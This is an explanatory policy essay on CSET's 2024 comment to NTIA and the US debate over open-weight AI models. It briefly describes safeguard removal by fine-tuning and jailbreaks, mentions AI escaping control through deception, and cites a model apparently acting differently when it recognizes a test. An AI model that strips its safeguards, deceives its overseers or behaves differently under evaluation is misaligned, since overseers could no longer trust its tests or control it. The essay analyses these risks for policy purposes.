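# CSET's 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight dual-use foundation models

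## What did NTIA ask, and why?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and says it works mainly on broadband, radio spectrum and the growth of the internet (NTIA, 2024). It asked about AI models because President Biden had assigned it the subject in an executive order four months earlier. One reply came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. NTIA reported to the president in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks of such models but not restricting them for now.

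### What happens when a developer releases the weights

A model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output using a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it behaves. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the developer's goals. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who already has the weights can avoid that expense. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

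The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets others use the model, if at all, through a website or a programming interface (API). NTIA examined the consequences of that choice in its July 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

Users can change an open-weight model. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. A small company can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Someone else can use the same method to train away the model's refusals and then share the altered copy. Stability AI built filters against sexual imagery into Stable Diffusion, an image generator it released in August 2022. Kapoor and colleagues recount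 that users easily got past the filters and that pornographic offshoots spread across the internet, including images resembling real people who had not consented.

Safeguards on closed models also fail, because users find wordings ("jailbreaks") that get past them and some developers let customers fine-tune the models through an API. But NTIA's point was that the developer of a closed model can screen what users send and mix safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data, and neither measure works reliably once the weights are on someone else's computer.

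The developer also has no log to inspect and no account to close when someone runs the model at home. Kapoor and colleagues noted, however, that companies hosting models for customers know which models those customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Many users choose open-weight models for privacy. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' or customers' data to anyone.

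Nobody can undo a release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone with a copy can share it again. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. In March 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial license, but the weights quickly leaked. Irreversibility also makes flaws harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes the risks as irreversible after release and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

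### Degrees of openness

Weights are only one of the things a developer can release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) both sort models by how much their developers share, roughly as follows.

| What the developer shares | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | Claude 4 | Send requests and build applications on the replies |
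| Weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Run, alter and probe the model on their own machines |
| Weights, code and training data, with limits on use | BLOOM | Also study how the developer made the model, within the license |
| Weights, code, training data and documentation | OLMo | Reproduce the model independently and modify it |

A researcher who has only a model's weights can fine-tune the model, attack it or study its internal workings. Tracing a bias to its origin is harder because it requires comparing the model with its training data. Access to the data also helps in judging test scores, since a high score may reflect memorization more than ability if the test questions were in the training data. Outsiders who cannot see the data may be unable to tell whether they were.

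Most models that people call "open source" come without training data or training code. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open source software licenses, accepts a "sufficiently detailed" account of the training data in place of the data themselves, though this is still disputed. There is also no agreed scale for measuring openness. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes one proposal with six tiers and another with three. Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that period.

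Kapoor and colleagues defined open models simply by whether the developer releases the weights, because releasing them gives up exclusive control over what others do with the model. The White House used the same criterion.

### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. In section 4.6, the White House acknowledged that making model weights public could do a lot for innovation but could also endanger security, for example by letting users strip out a model's safeguards. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations. The consultation had to cover the dangers of fine-tuning models and removing their safeguards,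 the benefits to research, including safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage those risks and benefits. The work fell to NTIA because its head is the assistant secretary named in the order.

The assignment covered only "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many purposes. To count as dual-use under the order, it also needs at least tens of billions of parameters, the term the order uses for a model's learned numbers. And it must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

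- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for use in powerful cyberattacks
- escaping human control through deception

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This seems right for open-weight models, since users may be able to remove the safeguards.

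The size requirement is harder to defend. NTIA interpreted it as a threshold of 10 billion parameters, then acknowledged that many highly capable open-weight models were smaller than that and that newer small models were matching older large ones. Its report also covered biological design tools (software for designing DNA sequences or organisms) of any size, because they could be used in weapons. NTIA treated the danger requirement more loosely, using "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms while noting that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

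### The request for comment

NTIA announced its request on February 21, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on February 26. Comments were due by March 27. Respondents had only 30 days to address nine numbered questions with a total of 39 lettered sub-questions, though they could answer only some.

NTIA first asked how to define "open" and "widely available," and whether the test should be a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. Under the same heading, it asked how long after a closed model is deployed an open-weight model of similar performance appears, and what would change that interval. This second question looks more consequential, because if the interval is long and fairly predictable, officials can study closed models to anticipate what the public will soon be able to download.

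In Questions 2 and 3, NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of open-weight models compared with closed ones. It asked about new ways governments or private groups could threaten infrastructure, public health or democracy, and which risks were the most severe and which the most likely. The possible benefits it listed included competition, scientific research, AI safety and national security. In Question 4, it asked whether releasing other components alongside the weights would change the balance of risks and benefits.

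NTIA asked its technical questions under number 5. It wanted to know which tests of a model could help determine the risks of releasing it, whether there are effective safeguards for models whose weights are public, and whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost, and how reliably. Five months later, NTIA answered the last question itself, saying that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed".

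Question 6 was about law and business, including lessons from the history of open source software and how license terms affect competition. Question 7, the longest, was about who should govern these models and how. NTIA asked what role the US government should have in setting risk metrics, writing standards, and supporting or restricting the availability of weights. It also asked whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards, and who should write those standards.

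In question 8, NTIA asked how to make decisions while the technology keeps changing. It wanted to know whether the computing power used in training would remain a useful measure of risk, and which other measures would "stand the test of time". Elsewhere in the order, the White House had used computing power to decide which models must be reported to the government, setting the threshold at more than 10²⁶ training operations. In question 9, NTIA asked for anything the other questions had missed.

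NTIA proposed no rule of its own in the request. It received 332 comments, and held two public events besides.

### Marginal risk

In question 2, NTIA asked respondents to compare the risks of open weights with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". The difference is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already pose. For example, releasing an open-weight model that gives accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic may add little risk if people can find the same information with a web search.

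Kapoor and colleagues published the fullest treatment of the idea on February 27, the day after the request appeared. The paper's lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and its co-authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models. In the first three of its six steps, an analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then presents evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

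They tried the method on two cases. The first was sexual imagery of real people altered without their consent. The risk predates open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with older techniques. Some defenses existed, mainly online platforms removing the images. But people with no expertise can use open models that have been fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and real incidents had already occurred. Many of the models run on a phone or a laptop, so controlling their spread is not generally feasible. They judged the marginal risk considerable and good defenses hard to find.

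They judged the risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, they knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Their judgment, which was about the models of early 2024, depends heavily on their stated assumption that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that improving models will not upset the balance between attack and defense.

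The authors also scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, one from each area of misuse: spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to their targets), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six were incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for instance, made no comparison with information already available on the internet. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, addressed every step. Thiel and colleagues established a baseline by finding that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also had evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models.

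It is easy to read too much into the six-out-of-seven result, because Kapoor and colleagues picked one study per area and some of those studies never set out to compare open models with anything. They said that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The study they scored on intimate imagery was incomplete, for example, yet they found considerable marginal risk there themselves. Their review showed that most areas lacked persuasive evidence of added risk in early 2024, but it did not establish how large the risk was.

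NTIA based its report on marginal risk and found that commenters generally agreed with this choice. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, and greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or other technology. For any policy that would restrict weights, NTIA also required that future releases pose a risk beyond that of the models already in circulation, which no restriction could recall.

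That last condition can let the total risk grow large if each new model is compared with the ones already out, because every release in a series can pass by adding only a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this objection to marginal risk in general. NTIA anticipated part of the objection when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

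### CSET

CSET is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. It opened in early 2019 to give policymakers analysis of emerging technologies and their implications for national and international security, and AI has been a main subject from the start. Its founding grant of $55 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. In 2021 CSET announced that a larger agreement with its main funder had raised its total funding above $100 million. Technology companies give much less. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Apple, Google Research, Microsoft and Scale AI among donors of $15,000 to $199,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia in a lower band. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is listed between $200,000 and $499,999. Some of these donors had a commercial interest in the answer to NTIA's questions.

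## What did CSET tell NTIA?

A search found no full copy of CSET's comment. NTIA collected the comments on Regulations.gov, under docket number NTIA–2023–0009, and quoted five passages from CSET's in the endnotes to its July 2024 report. The passages come from pages 2, 4, 10, 11 and 16, so the comment was at least 16 pages long. The endnotes do not name its authors. CSET does not describe a misuse of open-weight models or a threat to national security, or take a position on restricting weights, in any of the five passages.

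CSET also published an article on open models on March 12, 2024, fifteen days before the comment deadline. The article covers misuse and national security at length, but it is separate from the comment and cannot establish what CSET told NTIA about either topic.

### The five passages NTIA quoted

On page 2, CSET answered NTIA's question about how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It said the best method might be to ask developers about their models' performance and their release plans, though developers might not have "the will or obligation to provide such information". Several other respondents compared models that were already out and gave estimates ranging from about six months to a year and a half. CSET's method has an advantage over theirs because the interval depends partly on whether a company with a strong model decides to publish the weights, and past releases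 are a poor guide to that decision.

CSET itself identified the weakness. The executive order helped a little by requiring developers of certain dual-use models to give the government their safety test results, but the government cannot tell from those results when a company intends to release weights.

In the passage on competition, from page 4, CSET wrote that downloadable weights "may reduce the concentration of power in the AI industry", since the original developer no longer controls who can use the model. NTIA quoted this alongside comments from the investment firm a16z and the chipmaker Intel, which both made the stronger claim that open weights do increase competition or help startups. Intel based its claim on the cost of entry rather than on control over access.

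CSET was more doubtful on page 10, where it wrote that more study was needed on what kinds of research open weights make possible and how that might bring new companies into the market. It thought many newcomers might lack both the data to fine-tune a downloaded model and the computing power to experiment with it at scale. It suggested that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal program to share computing power and data with researchers, might ease the shortage. CSET's comment was the only one NTIA quoted in that endnote.

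CSET's comment was also the only one NTIA quoted in the endnote that draws on page 11, about biological design tools. CSET wrote that academic labs had developed most of these tools and released them as open models because the life sciences value sharing highly. Keeping the weights private would mean offering the tools through an API, and many academics lack the time, money or infrastructure to run one. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argues that rules designed for language models may work less well on these tools, because they need less computing power to train and are often open source. Evo, a model trained on DNA with about 7 billion parameters, falls below the executive order's size threshold.

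A ban on releasing the weights of such tools would therefore mainly affect university labs, and some might stop sharing their tools altogether. This argument concerns the drawbacks of a restriction, and the quoted passage does not address how dangerous the tools are.

The last passage, from page 16, qualifies the National Association of Manufacturers' claim that public weights let outsiders check whether a model is fit for its purpose. NTIA said this benefit may depend on what else the developer releases, and quoted CSET in support. CSET had written that many open models come with documentation, but that the level of detail varies "dramatically". It had also called for more research on how the degree of access affects outsiders' ability to evaluate a model.

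In two of the five passages CSET called for more research, and in a third it recommended asking companies for facts that were not public. That fits NTIA's eventual conclusion that there was too little evidence to settle the matter. A citation shows that NTIA used the comment, but we can't infer from it that CSET brought NTIA to that conclusion.

### CSET's article on open models

NTIA credits the article, *Open Foundation Models*, to K. Miller in an endnote. The passages from pages 10 and 16 of the comment closely match sentences in the article, so the two documents probably share some drafting. But the article has nothing like the passage on biological design tools or the advice about asking developers for their release plans.

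CSET asked in the article what might happen if the US government left open models unregulated, given what AI could do in early 2024. It thought the usual division into camps for and against openness was too simple. Many effects of openness are ambiguous or hard to measure, and people tend to resolve the uncertainty in favor of what they already care about most. Even people with the same priority can disagree. Some who put safety first favor open weights because more people can find and fix flaws, while others oppose them because anyone can remove the safeguards.

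The article goes through five priorities, listing the possible benefits, risks and unclear effects of open models for each. The benefits and risks are most directly opposed for national security. CSET defined the national security goal as fostering AI research at home while minimizing that of adversaries. Much of the open-source software ecosystem and many of the organizations doing open AI research were in the United States and allied countries. The United States might therefore gain more from open research than its adversaries would, and have more influence over international norms. Open models could also give governments a common basis for assessing the technology when they work together on policy.

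The risk arises because adversaries can download the same models. US export controls are meant to limit the computing power available to China, which makes it harder to train large models there. A Chinese lab that downloads an open-weight model needs only enough computing power to fine-tune it, and many open models are small and easy to use. CSET concluded that the controls may do less than expected to stop China from developing advanced models for national security purposes.

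This argument seems stronger for using AI than for leading in it. A lab that fine-tunes a downloaded model gets a version suited to its own needs, but its rivals have the same starting model. The lab would probably still need a lot of computing power to build a generally more capable model. CSET gave no example of an adversary gaining a military advantage from open weights.

It also listed two reasons for doubt. First, developers in China, the United Arab Emirates and France were already releasing capable open models (CSET named DeepSeek, TII and Mistral AI), and nobody knew how much those developers had relied on American releases. Their success also matters for the supposed benefit of a US-led ecosystem, which lasts only as long as the US and its allies lead it. Second, governments might consider open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work and turn to closed models built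 with a developer's help. In that case, open weights would matter less to the military balance, whoever released them.

CSET treated the other four priorities in the same way. These are some of the main entries.

| Priority | Possible benefit | Possible risk | What CSET called unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | Academics and small companies can adapt models they could not afford to train | Developers of closed models lose revenue and invest less in expensive research | How far shortages of data and computing power limit the benefit |
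| Visibility and oversight | Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub help track who releases models and new versions | Users can alter and run models in private | How much developers will disclose about their training methods |
| Safety and security | More people can look for flaws and fix them | Anyone can remove safeguards, and users of altered copies may not install fixes | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
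| Balance of power in industry | The original developer does not control how others use the model | Smaller companies come to rely on the few that can train large models | Whether the most capable models will stay with a few companies |

CSET warned readers not to count the entries, because most of the effects differ in kind and a longer list of risks does not mean a greater risk. It marked the effects that also apply to closed models. For example, an undiscovered flaw in a model can carry over into versions that others build from it, whether or not the weights are public. These marks give a rough indication of marginal risk, but CSET did not estimate how much open weights add to any of the effects.

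CSET thought officials could feasibly focus oversight of open-weight models on a handful of companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, that had developed many of the popular models others fine-tune. It is harder to oversee the many altered versions, which often get less rigorous testing than the originals.

The malicious uses CSET listed were disinformation, scams, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and help with cyberattacks, such as writing spear-phishing messages. CSET did not rank the threats or say how often they occurred. Most of the article describes plausible effects that "may" occur, so it is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as evidence for any of them.

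### What CSET wanted the government to find out

CSET recommended that NTIA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, do research and consult outsiders to reduce the uncertainty. Its questions follow the five priorities:

- What research have open models made possible that closed models have not, and how much do limited resources and partial openness reduce the benefit?
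- How far do open models, American or foreign, help adversaries keep pace in AI? Does that help those countries in national security, and enough to be a significant concern for the United States?
- How much of the open ecosystem can the government see, does seeing more of it make oversight easier or harder, and how could the government promote transparency?
- How many developers adopt safety measures, and how does removing those measures affect the risk of misuse?
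- How far can established companies turn open models to their own advantage, and does this concentrate power further?

The first question is probably the easiest to study, since researchers publish their work and usually name the models they used. CSET addressed it in 2025. The second is much harder because an adversary might keep pace in research without gaining anything in security, so each needs its own evidence, some of which is likely to be secret. As CSET recognized, the fourth depends on the third, because nobody can count the safety measures on models they cannot see.

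CSET did not say what answers would justify restricting weights. An official could carry out the whole program and still not know whether, for example, a modest gain for China should outweigh a large gain for university research. CSET may have deliberately left this hardest part of the decision to the government, since it argued that such judgments depend on priorities.

CSET did propose one measure that the government could adopt before all the questions are answered. The government could require organizations that release foundation models to disclose general information about a model's design, the resources used to train it and its intended use. CSET called these requirements "non-burdensome" and thought such policies might reduce risk without undermining the benefits of openness. The information would also help officials weigh the other priorities.

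The case for disclosure seems good but limited. Disclosure is far less burdensome than a ban, and a developer that has trained a large model already has the information. But officials would learn little from it about misuse, which mostly happens after release, and CSET acknowledged that malicious users will not be transparent about what they do. CSET also said more transparency might help attackers find weaknesses. General facts about design and purpose probably carry less of that risk than detailed technical documentation.

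CSET ended its recommendations by warning against "overweighting hypothetical risks from unrealized AI capabilities". It said restrictions based on such risks could concentrate power in fewer companies, slow innovation or drive developers abroad, even if the feared capabilities never arrived. CSET still wanted policymakers to reconsider the balance as specific new capabilities appeared.

CSET also warned against assuming that open models would always be far behind closed ones. Better algorithms, more efficient computing and better training data could reduce the cost of building a capable model. A company could also close the gap at once by publishing the weights of a leading model. CSET therefore advised policymakers to consider how the risks and benefits would change if the most advanced models were open.

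The two warnings are compatible if planning starts from what closed models can already do, even though one is against speculating about the future and the other requires some speculation. Officials can test a capability in a closed model and ask what would happen if anyone could download it, without guessing about capabilities that no model has yet. How much time they have to do this depends on the interval that CSET suggested asking the developers about (page 2 of its comment).

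## What did NTIA recommend, and is it safe to wait for evidence?

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and build the capacity to respond if the risks grew. The two other policies it considered were restricting some weights right away and accepting or actively promoting openness.

### The three options

The government could restrict weights by banning the release of certain models, controlling exports, licensing the companies that receive weights, or making developers widen access in stages. NTIA thought restrictions on models trained on biological data might make it harder to design biological weapons, and that restrictions on the most advanced models might keep rival countries from building on them. But restrictions would make models harder for outsiders to examine, slow research on safety and bias, and perhaps drive investment and researchers abroad. Foreign developers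 could also keep releasing weights. Some respondents argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, a question NTIA left to the courts.

Under the most permissive option, the government would leave companies and researchers to find and reduce the risks, and might also support open models through subsidies and procurement. Small businesses and academics would probably gain the most. NTIA objected that officials would be less able to see risks developing. If a model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign government to an amateur could use it.

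NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to permanently rule them out. It added that a ban would cut off some of the evidence, since researchers learn about risks by studying models they can download. That is true of research on how people alter and misuse open models, but a ban on releasing weights would not prevent tests of closed models, which would provide much of the evidence NTIA wanted.

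Monitoring requires expert staff in many agencies, burdens small companies, and could expose trade secrets if disclosure is compulsory. NTIA also acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of the risks. The advice to wait therefore depended on a system that the government still had to build. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, argues that openness can make AI less safe if nobody can detect and respond to misuse.

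### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA recommended three steps. In the first, the government would collect evidence. It would standardize tests and audits, and require them for some closed models where the law allows. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, planned to test leading models before and after deployment. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

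Officials would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track how far open-weight models trail closed ones. NTIA wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers for this work, because the harm a model does depends partly on who uses it and what the law allows.

The last step is to act, but crossing a threshold would only oblige the government to consider it. Under NTIA's standard, a model's marginal risks would have to "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits to justify restricting it. The government could then forbid a release, allow access only through a hosted service, or tell hosting sites not to carry the weights. NTIA thought existing export law might provide the authority but did not examine the question in detail. Many of its other suggestions don't involve restricting models, including controls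 on physical materials, better filters for spear-phishing emails, and support for victims of AI-generated abuse.

### A worked threshold

NTIA did not propose any actual thresholds, but an appendix gives one example of how officials might reach a decision. The risk in the example is that AI enables more people to make a weapon. The two indicators are how much education a person would need to make one with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. Evaluators would test leading open and closed models, and specialists would judge how much difference the models' help makes. The grid below lists the responses the government would then consider.

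| Source of the materials | Average adult | Specialized bachelor's degree, or hobbyist | Specialized master's degree | Specialized doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
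| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific supplies. "Fine-tuning" means placing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models through an API.

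Tests might show that someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make the weapon with supplies that a specialty seller can legally sell to anyone. The government would then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, the government would consider restricting only the materials. If the law already regulated the materials heavily, the government would do nothing until a hobbyist could make the weapon, and would then consider restricting the models.

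The grid is useful because officials who use it have to compare restricting models with the alternatives. But it leaves out the models' benefits, which NTIA wanted officials to weigh when setting thresholds. It also doesn't distinguish a danger in a closed model from a danger in a model that people have already downloaded, even though restricting weights can do little once people have them.

### Why parameter counts make a poor threshold

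NTIA used two of Meta's models to show how quickly the executive order's size requirement went out of date. Llama 2 70B meets the requirement with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B, released after the order, has 8 billion and does not meet it, yet it outperforms the older model on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools also fall below the requirement, with only hundreds of millions of parameters, and a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video.

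The computing power used in training also becomes outdated as a measure of a model's ability. NTIA cited "Mosaic's Law", a rule of thumb from the former head of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. NTIA recommended using such measures only as a first filter, then considering the training data, the range of tasks a model can do, its test results and how many people use it.

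Falling costs also make it unclear whether to raise or lower a threshold. As small models become more capable, the government has reason to cover more of them. But if thousands of people can train such models, the government may be unable to enforce a rule that covers all of those models. NTIA noted both effects and did not choose between them.

### Leading indicators and the policymaking runway

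Even a good threshold has limited use if officials learn that a model has crossed it only after people have downloaded the weights. NTIA therefore asked for leading indicators, measurements officials can use to anticipate a capability or risk before it appears in open-weight models. The main one is what closed models can already do, since open-weight models are likely to match them within months or years. Another is how fast open-weight and closed models are each improving on complex tasks. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones.

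The estimates in the comments varied widely. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared benchmark scores and put the gap at about 18 months. Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, put it at 6 to 12 months and thought specialized uses might take longer. Stability AI thought the gap was narrowing. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only about 8 months to rival GPT-3.5.

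That fall is less impressive than it looks. Stability AI's first comparison was with GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, but OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, making the full weights public within nine months.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, used the same closed model as Stability AI but arrived at roughly two years in its comment, *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). MIRI counted 21 months from the release of GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to that of Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Stability AI's 8 months seem to run from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. Of the 13-month difference, 8 months come from the starting date and 5 from the choice of open model.

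Meta told NTIA that no general estimate of the gap between open and closed models was possible. EleutherAI pointed out that open models depend on funding that a few wealthy backers could withdraw. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, said the gap might widen because training a leading model would soon cost more than $1 billion, the leading companies were keeping their methods secret, and good training data were becoming scarce. Mistral AI had already kept its newest flagship model closed. The gap has not widened in cybersecurity, at least, where the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July 2026, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

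An average gap is of limited help to officials because they need to know how long they have to prepare for a particular dangerous capability. That time could be longer or shorter than the gap on general benchmarks.

### Can the evidence come too late?

MIRI called releasing weights "an irreversible action". A government that waits for proof of harm therefore cannot take the model back once it has the proof. MIRI thought the models of early 2024 were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it saw a case for making them more open so that outsiders could study them, but it worried about the precedent for later models. It wanted developers to release weights only if they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm.

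MIRI doubted that testing could provide this confidence, because new prompting methods, added software and fine-tuning can all bring out abilities that testers missed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, the DNA model, which someone fine-tuned less than a month after its release on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This showed that a developer's decision to leave something out of a model is not final, though it did not show that Evo was dangerous. Withers raised a similar concern about cyberattacks, since a hostile government could fine-tune a downloaded model on private data that no outside tester has.

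In its summary, *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy called for the government to get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive, and for keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA could easily accept the first recommendation, but the second requires a way to identify high-risk models before their release, which NTIA's thresholds were supposed to provide.

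NTIA conceded much of the objection. It wrote that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models concerned. Its answer was to test closed models, so that officials could find a danger while a company still controlled access to it. This answer needs four premises:

- Closed models reach dangerous capabilities before open-weight models do.
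- Tests reveal those capabilities, including ones that fine-tuning could add.
- The government can run the tests, make a decision and bring a rule into force before the runway ends.
- The rule covers the developers who would otherwise release the weights.

Closed general-purpose language models have usually been ahead of open ones. But most biological design tools come from academic labs that release them openly, as CSET told NTIA, so a dangerous capability may not appear in a closed tool first. Officials would then have to test the open tools before release. NTIA's proposed criteria for pre-release testing could allow this if they covered tools well below the executive order's size threshold.

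MIRI's objection is strongest against the premise about testing. MIRI did say that a test could give some confidence about misuse if an evaluator used every feasible enhancement to get a model's help with a dangerous task and still failed. But nobody can test a model with enhancements that don't exist yet. MIRI also warned that a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, and cited an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Tests of a closed model can therefore give useful warning of a danger, but finding none is much weaker evidence that a comparable open-weight model would be safe.

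The premise about time seems the weakest. President Biden's order allowed about nine months for a consultation and a report, and the report imposed no restrictions. Stability AI estimated that open-weight developers could match a new closed model in less time than that. Passing a new law would probably take more than nine months.

The government could save time by preparing rules before it needs them. The Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department prepare narrow export controls for models with worrying biological capabilities, but not impose them that year. This seems the best way to make NTIA's approach safer, because drafting a rule takes few resources and restricts nobody. NTIA's plan to list possible responses to each risk would do some of this preparation, but officials would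 still have to turn a listed response into a rule.

A rule also might not cover the right developers. The US government began reviewing new frontier models in 2026, but open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Officials can still learn from the closed models they review, but the exemption leaves out the check NTIA wanted before developers publish weights. *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, opposes both a ban on open models and the exemption.

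### Would restrictions work?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considered acting too soon the greater danger. In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, Castro (2024) argued that restrictions would do little to reduce the risks while slowing innovation and reducing competition. Castro's main precedent was the US restrictions on exporting strong encryption. In 1991, while these were in force, Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to see that the controls kept encryption from American users and businesses but not from criminals.

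Castro expected restrictions on open models to fail in the same way. China and other countries would supply the models instead, and American developers might move abroad. Castro preferred rules for particular uses, such as safety rules for self-driving cars, to rules for image-recognition models, which have thousands of uses. When bank robbers began using getaway cars, the government improved policing instead of banning cars.

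This argument works only if people who want a restricted capability can get it elsewhere and the government can prevent the harm later. In 2024, the encryption analogy only weakly supported the first condition. One programmer could write PGP, but only a few companies could train a leading AI model, so restricting those companies might have delayed the spread of such models.

Hedlin reports that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. This strengthens the premise, because a restriction that applied only to American developers would achieve less than it would have in 2024. But it also counts against Castro's claim about American leadership, because Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models even though NTIA had advised against restricting American ones.

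Whether the second premise holds depends on the harm. Email filters can stop many scams, and the police can investigate the rest. Relying on later defenses is riskier with a pathogen, which might spread widely before anyone identified it. Controls on laboratory materials would help, but a single failure could be catastrophic.

MIRI and Castro disagree most about who should have to produce the evidence. MIRI wanted developers to release a model only if they could be confident that it was safe, while Castro opposed broad restrictions without evidence that open models make a serious risk worse. NTIA was closer to Castro, since it wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted access. It may be a mistake to apply one standard to every risk. A government can reasonably wait for evidence about limited harms that it can correct later, and demand more of developers where one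 release could lead to mass deaths. NTIA's risk-by-risk thresholds leave room for this, though NTIA did not propose different standards of proof.

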